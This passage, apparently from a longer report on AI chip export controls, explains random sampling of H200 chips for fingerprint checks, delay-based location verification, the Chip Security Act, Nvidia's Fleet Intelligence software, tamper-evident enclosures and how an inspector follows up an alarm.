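Suppose the inspector checks the 299 chips by individual fingerprint, and the check wrongly rejects 1.2% of genuine chips. This rate is illustrative, because Tee and Happel didn't measure how often a threshold would reject a genuine H200.

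At this rate, 299 checks on a fleet with no replaced chips produce about 3.6 false alarms on average, with a 97% chance of at least one. If 1% of the chips have been replaced and the check detects all of those it tests, the same 299 checks should produce about three real alarms and 3.6 false ones, so more than half the alarms would be false. Checking the whole fleet every day would produce about 120 false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore them.

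### Why the inspector has to draw the sample

The formula works only if every chip is equally likely to be selected. If an operator has replaced 100 of 10,000 chips and can choose which 299 are checked, it will choose from the other 9,900, and the check will find no replacements.

The operator should hand over a complete list of serial numbers and rack positions before the inspector draws random numbers to select chips. The checks should follow before anyone has time to move hardware. If the operator worries that the inspector will pick chips unfairly, both sides can contribute to the random numbers. A selected chip that is reported as away for repair should count as unverified until the operator produces it. Otherwise, the operator could hide every replaced chip by reporting it as away for repair.

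The inspector should draw individual chips at random, even though this means opening many more servers. Examining all eight chips in each of 38 randomly chosen servers would save time and still cover 304 chips, but it works much less well if the replaced chips are concentrated in a few servers. One hundred replaced chips could fill just 13 of the company's 1,250 servers, and 38 random servers would have only a one-in-three chance of including any of those 13.

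### Measuring distance by delay

A chip can pass every identity check and still be in the wrong country. Location verification uses a landmark server, a trusted computer whose position is known. The server sends the chip an unpredictable challenge, the chip answers, and the server measures the total delay T. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If the chip needs at least a time t to work out its answer, its distance d from the server can be at most

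d = 300 km/ms × (T − t) / 2.

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Suppose a landmark server in Singapore, about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur, gets an answer after 8 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign it. The chip is then within 300 km/ms × 7 ms / 2 = 1,050 km of Singapore. This rules out China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, but the chip could still be in Jakarta. Answers to servers in several places narrow the area.

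The limit is loose because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and busy networks add more delay. An answer that takes 40 milliseconds could therefore come from a chip in Beijing, but it doesn't show that the chip is there. The inspector can repeat the challenge many times and use the fastest answer, because a single genuine fast answer establishes the limit.

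Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute for landmark servers in checking where chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. It also cites estimates by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The real cost might be lower, because a demonstration with H100s used rented Google servers.

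### A fast signature or a slow fingerprint

The server also has to know that the declared chip sent the answer. Otherwise, a decoy near Kuala Lumpur could answer for a chip in China. The chip usually proves its identity by signing the challenge with its private key. If signing takes 1 millisecond, give or take 10%, the timing is uncertain by 0.1 milliseconds, which makes the chip's distance uncertain by 15 km. The method fails if the owner extracts the key.

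*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes using an individual fingerprint as the answer instead, but one fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds to compute. If the verifier knows this time only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 29 ms, which corresponds to 300 km/ms × 29 ms / 2 = 4,350 km. This is roughly the distance from Singapore to Beijing, so the check could not distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China. An uncertainty of 4.6% would cover the whole Earth.

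To locate a chip to within 100 km, the verifier would have to know the computing time to within 0.7 milliseconds, or about 0.02%. Tee and Happel recognise that the check would be weaker if the computing time varied or if someone deliberately sped up the computation. They don't report how much the 2.9-second computing time varies from run to run, so it isn't yet known how accurately their fingerprint would locate a chip.

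Combining a signature check with a fingerprint check helps less than it seems to, because neither result ties the genuine chip to the device that signed. A fast signature shows that something with the key is nearby, and a matching fingerprint suggests that the genuine chip exists and can respond. A much faster fingerprint would solve this problem, but until someone develops one, the inspector needs physical evidence that the key has stayed in the chip and the chip has stayed in the building.

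### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill against AI chip smuggling introduced in May 2025, has made location verification a political issue in the United States. A House text on Congress.wiki would have required location verification for exported AI chips within 180 days. An August 2025 amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) extended the deadline to a year but still called for a mechanism "that permits location verification". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that this version no longer required companies to add location tracking.

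A detailed text from June 2026 is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which Bill Huizenga, a Republican sponsor, offered as an addition to the House defence bill. It gives the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Location verification with a landmark server is one option, and the text also accepts:

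- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by a US company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips;
- any other mechanism that the department finds sufficiently convincing.

The "attestations" in the text are company statements, unrelated to the signed reports that chips produce. The requirement applies to exports and transfers, so it is unclear whether it would cover the H200s already in Kuala Lumpur.

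The final rule may also require companies to report evidence of tampering and any chip whose mechanism fails to confirm that the chip hasn't been diverted. The March version required the rule to include this duty. The department must study ways to prevent tampering within two years and estimate what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. That estimate would be very useful to inspectors, because a safeguard that costs a million dollars per chip to defeat is good enough for most purposes. The department can waive the requirements under certain conditions, including an undue burden on US competitiveness.

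Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. She says she has no legal experience, but her practical point is sound, and the June text still uses "periodic". The department could fix this in its rule by requiring unannounced visits and samples chosen by the inspector.

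The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in Business Standard on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence act, but Congress had neither released nor passed the final package. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the bill's chances looked good. Eastland's sources said it had changed very little in the negotiations. She describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests location verification remained optional. The June version is not final, so compliance would depend on the enacted text.

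The sponsors argue that tracking would expose smuggling and so allow looser export controls. A 2025 version of the *Chip Security Act* from Rep. Huizenga's office says that foreign partners could then receive larger shipments with less paperwork. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

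One of the two main objections from Nvidia and its trade association is about security. After Chinese authorities questioned the safety of its chips, Nvidia said that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law also warned that the bill could create new vulnerabilities. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids kill switches. That slightly overstates the June text, which says only that the Act doesn't direct the department to require them. Still, location verification doesn't need a kill switch, because a chip can sign a challenge without letting anyone switch it off. The remaining risk is that attackers find a flaw in the added software, as they do in other firmware.

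The other objection is that the technology may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives told him privately the company could implement the requirements. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. The H100 demonstration is better evidence that the basic method works. "Untested" is a fairer criticism than "infeasible", because a demonstration can't establish the error rate for a whole fleet.

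Critics also worry that foreign customers who distrust tracked chips might buy from a Chinese company such as Huawei instead, although Transformer noted in 2025 that Huawei was far behind in quality and scale.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has since introduced its own tracking requirement. On 30 November 2026, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI, so the company in Kuala Lumpur would be one.

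The operator installs a small open-source program on each server to collect measurements and send them to a service run by Nvidia. According to Converge Digest, the measurements include the chip's workload, power use, temperature and memory errors. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, and that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

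The software can also check signed firmware measurements, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says this works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation, so the inspector in the example would have to request attestation separately. The article notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

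The measurements are useful for deciding which chips to inspect first. If an H200 stops reporting for six hours and then returns with a different temperature pattern, an inspector should add it to the next physical check, in addition to the random sample. The measurements are less reliable if the operator is dishonest, because the operator controls the servers that run the program. Publishing the source code lets customers see what the program collects, but it doesn't show that a particular server runs an unmodified copy.

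Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes. The software monitors 100,000 GPUs, but that figure doesn't show how many diverted chips it would catch.

### Tamper-evident enclosures

An inspector who can't visit every day can put the servers in enclosures that show whether someone has opened them. The simplest is a locked cage with numbered seals. A forger can copy a number, so a better seal contains a random pattern, such as glitter in clear varnish, which the inspector checks the same way as an optical package tag. An active enclosure has fine electrical tracks in its walls and a battery-powered circuit that monitors them. If someone drills through a track, the circuit records the time or erases a secret key.

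Sealed enclosures make key-based location verification more reliable, because extracting a key normally requires taking the chip to a laboratory. An intact seal is evidence that the chip hasn't left its server since the last visit, so a fast, correctly signed answer is more likely to come from the chip itself.

Sealed enclosures are awkward to use in a working data centre. Air or coolant has to get in, cables have to get out, and technicians need to replace broken parts. If 5% of the 10,000 chips needed repair each year, someone would have to open an enclosure about 500 times a year, or more than once a day. Each opening needs a witness or a reliable recording, and a new seal afterwards. Accidental damage also causes false alarms, so a buyer should ask how many intact seals inspectors wrongly rejected in tests, and how many secret openings they missed. A seal also can't reveal tampering that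 happened before someone applied it, for example at the factory.

For the company in Kuala Lumpur, a sensible schedule would be to request attestation from every chip after each restart and firmware update, and to send location challenges several times a day at irregular times. The inspector could check the fingerprints of 299 randomly chosen chips every month, and make unannounced visits twice a year to examine the seals and open a random sample of servers. Fingerprint checks can be much more frequent than physical inspections because they interrupt customers' work for only a few seconds.

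### After an alarm

Suppose four of the 299 fingerprints fail in one month. A fleet of genuine chips would produce about that many failures, so the inspector shouldn't accuse anyone yet. The inspector should first repeat the measurement some hours later, with a new enrolled seed and the driver version used at enrolment. If failures are independent, a genuine chip has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of failing both checks. But a lasting cause, such as a new cooling system, could make it fail every time.

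If one chip fails again, the inspector needs a check that fails for different reasons, such as attestation, which doesn't depend on timing. If the chip can't sign with the declared key, it is probably a different chip. If it signs correctly, either something harmless has changed its fingerprint or someone has copied the key to another device, and only a physical inspection is likely to show which.

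The right second check depends on the suspected tampering:

| Tampering | Checks that can expose it | Checks that normally miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy or relabelled hardware | Switching it on; a cryptographic challenge; examining the package | Papers and stickers |
| Replacement by another type of chip | Attestation; memory and speed tests; platform fingerprint, if the types round differently | Papers and stickers |
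| Replacement by another chip of the same model | The declared chip's key; individual fingerprint | Speed tests; platform fingerprint |
| Chip moved elsewhere | Location verification; a site visit; seals | Attestation or a fingerprint without a time limit |
| Altered firmware or settings | Signed measurements compared with approved versions | Individual fingerprint; product certification |
| Altered FPGA bitstream | Hash of the loaded file; readback | Individual fingerprint; any comparison with an already corrupted file |
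| Hidden circuit from design or manufacture | Imaging; recomputing answers on a different kind of chip; power or radiation compared with a trusted chip | Attestation; individual fingerprint; hash of the weights |
| Swapped model | Recomputing answers; comparing many answers with those of the declared model; hashing the weights in attested software | Any check of the chip alone |
| Weights altered in memory | Recomputing answers; activity counters | Hash of the file before loading |

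If two different checks fail, or attestation is inconclusive, the operator should isolate the server by blocking new jobs and disconnecting it from the network. The server should stay switched on to preserve temporary evidence, such as a microcode update. If the second check requires a restart, the inspector has to save this evidence first.

The inspector then saves the raw fingerprint readings, the signed reports, the firmware versions and the server's logs. Both sides should keep a copy and a hash of each file, so that neither can change the record without the other noticing. They also photograph the server, seal it, and write down who handles it from then on. Customers' data may still be in memory, so both sides need to agree in advance on who may copy it.

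Next, representatives of both sides physically inspect the chip together. They compare the package with the manufacturer's photographs and a known genuine H200, then X-ray it if doubts remain. They open the package last, because the earlier tests can't be repeated on a destroyed chip.

If the inspection confirms one replacement among the 299, the best estimate for the fleet is about 33, with a 95% confidence interval from one to about 185. The inspector should examine the other seven chips in that server straight away, then those from the same delivery or repair shop, since whoever replaced one chip may have replaced others at the same time. These chips are not chosen at random, so the inspector has to leave them out when estimating the total and draw a new, larger sample from the rest of the fleet.
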